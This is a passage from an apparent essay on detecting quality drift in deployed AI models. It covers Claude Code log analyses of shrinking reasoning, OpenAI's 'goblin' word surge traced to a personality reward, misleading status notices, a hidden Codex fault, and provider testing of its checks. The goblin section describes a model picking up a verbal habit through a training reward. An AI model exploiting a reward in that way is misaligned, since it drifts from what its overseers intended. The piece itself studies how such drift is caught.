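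The analysis offers another explanation, that Claude was reasoning less. Each block of reasoning in the logs has a signature, and in 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the signature's length correlated at 0.97 with the reasoning's length. The analysis estimates from signatures alone that the median block shrank from 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February. It links the loss of quality to an update that began hiding the reasoning from users' logs on March 5.

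Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue* that this update hides the reasoning but doesn't reduce it. The analysis's estimates support him, since most of the decline came before the first hidden block. Cherny named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning: the lower default effort in early March, and "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model set the length of its reasoning. Adaptive thinking matches the mid-February drop better than anything in Anthropic's later account.

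Even that may not be the cause. The user who wrote the analysis said in the same thread that the reduced reasoning persisted with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking off. Another user found that these settings restored the earlier quality. If the first user had used these settings throughout, neither of Cherny's changes would explain the logs.

The work also changed. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. More than a quarter of March's requests came from subagents, helper agents that do research or review for the main agent. If the main agent left more of the reading to them, and the counts covered only its own calls, reads per edit would fall without any change in the model. Comparing the same kind of task within one project before and after would have reduced this doubt.

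Several other figures in the analysis are weaker than the tool shares:

- A script that detects phrases such as "good stopping point" went off 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to incidents of this kind, so phrases common in March had a better chance of being on the list. If it wasn't running in February, the zero means nothing.
- The text says that API requests rose 80-fold from February to March. It counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The February count is probably missing most of them.
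- To support the idea that Anthropic rations reasoning when its servers are busy, the analysis points out that the gap between the best and worst hours of the day grew from a factor of 2.6 to 8.8. Two early-morning hours, with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, cause all of that growth. Without them the factor is 2.6 again.

Anthropic had said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or time of day, and these hourly figures are consistent with that.

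The logs are strong evidence that the agent's behavior changed, but they are only weak evidence about why. Anthropic confirmed that users had been right to complain, but the causes it confirmed can't account for the largest shift in the data, which remains unexplained.

Other users in the Hacker News thread analyzed their own logs less carefully. One found 2.1 times as many expletives per message in the last 7 days as in the previous 21, and said that either the model or the user's patience had degraded. Another had language models rate 118 conversations and found signs of frustration in 43% of them, but had no conversations from before March for comparison. Several commenters pointed to an independent benchmark tracker for Claude Code that showed no problem at the time. The tracker may not have been sensitive enough, or its tasks may not have resembled the long sessions in which people had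 trouble. Benchmark tasks that start a new session and run without a pause could not have triggered the idle-session fault.

### A word that multiplied

Some changes are too small to matter in any one answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of them over several model versions. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal habits. The frequency didn't seem alarming, so OpenAI didn't look into it further until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more mentions.

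The source was an optional "Nerdy" personality. In training, the reward meant to encourage its playful style favored answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, on average about 78 times as many per answer as other answers. During training, mentions also rose in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers with them. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same problem.

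A drift statistic might have detected this earlier. If one answer in 10,000 contained "goblin" before the rise, a test on that word alone would need about 96,000 answers per window. Nobody would have chosen that word in advance, but a provider can test every word. A Bonferroni correction for 50,000 words raises the requirement only about fourfold, to roughly 400,000 answers, which is little for a service of ChatGPT's size but far too many for the shop. The harder problem is finding "goblin" among the other results, because a new model version changes the frequency of thousands of words, most of them harmlessly. Sorting the results by relative increase, or by how unevenly a word is spread over personalities, might have brought "goblin" near the top.

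### Notices from late 2026

Status pages are the quickest source of information from providers, but they are brief and their wording can mislead. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Eight minutes later it listed three affected parts of the API but gave no cause. On November 27, Anthropic posted *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), where "degraded performance" meant that more requests than usual were returning errors. A fix followed within minutes. Operators can see failed requests without a drift statistic, so an operator who uses status notices as ground truth for testing a drift monitor should first remove those that concern only errors or delays.

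A product name doesn't always identify a model either, even when the provider discloses a change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on updates released on August 6, says that ChatGPT was getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the old one. It distinguishes the two versions by their months of release, July and August. Someone who used ordinary ChatGPT to check an agent running in Codex would have been testing a different model with the same name.

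### Changes that never reach a published account

A change appears in these reports only if the provider's checks missed or underrated it before it reached users, someone then noticed the effect, and the provider found the cause and decided to publish it.

Providers' reports leave out the harmful changes that checks stopped, which makes the checks look worse than they are. Suppose a provider prepares 100 harmful changes, its checks stop 90, users notice four of the remaining ten, and the provider writes about three. Readers see only three changes, all of which passed the checks. They would see the same three if the provider had prepared only ten harmful changes and the checks had stopped none. The published cases therefore can't show how often a provider's checks fail.

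The second filter favors changes with striking symptoms. People post screenshots of Thai characters in an English answer, and they remember odd mentions of goblins. They would have nothing specific to point to if a fault made one answer in fifty slightly less accurate. The filter also makes users seem better at detecting faults than they are, because nobody publishes an account of a fault that users overlooked.

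Even an investigation can miss a fault. OpenAI's team investigated user complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on October 31 that the team had found a combination of smaller issues and gradual shifts in behavior rather than a single large cause. A user later traced another fault, which had been in the program since October 1. According to Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure had changed the settings passed to the commands that Codex runs, so they could behave differently from the same commands in the user's own terminal. The fault produced no error message and occurred only in release builds with certain setups. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the release. Comparing command running times between program versions on affected machines might have revealed the fault sooner,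 but an average over all users would have diluted its effect, as with Claude's misrouted requests.

Other complaints remain unresolved. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems didn't address a complaint from Reddit users that subagents' work was being delegated to the cheaper Haiku model. This may be a real change that Anthropic left out, an older practice that users had only just noticed, or an error. A firm that records which model handled each subagent call could check for a change by calculating PSI on the models' shares of those calls. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Users who expect a denial may stop sending the reports that providers rely on.

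A provider can test how well its checks detect faults without waiting for an accident. It can reintroduce a known fault on a test system, expose a chosen share of realistic requests to it (such as 16%, 1% or 0.1%), and count how often the checks raise an alarm. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken versions of its serving software, but it did not publish their detection rates.
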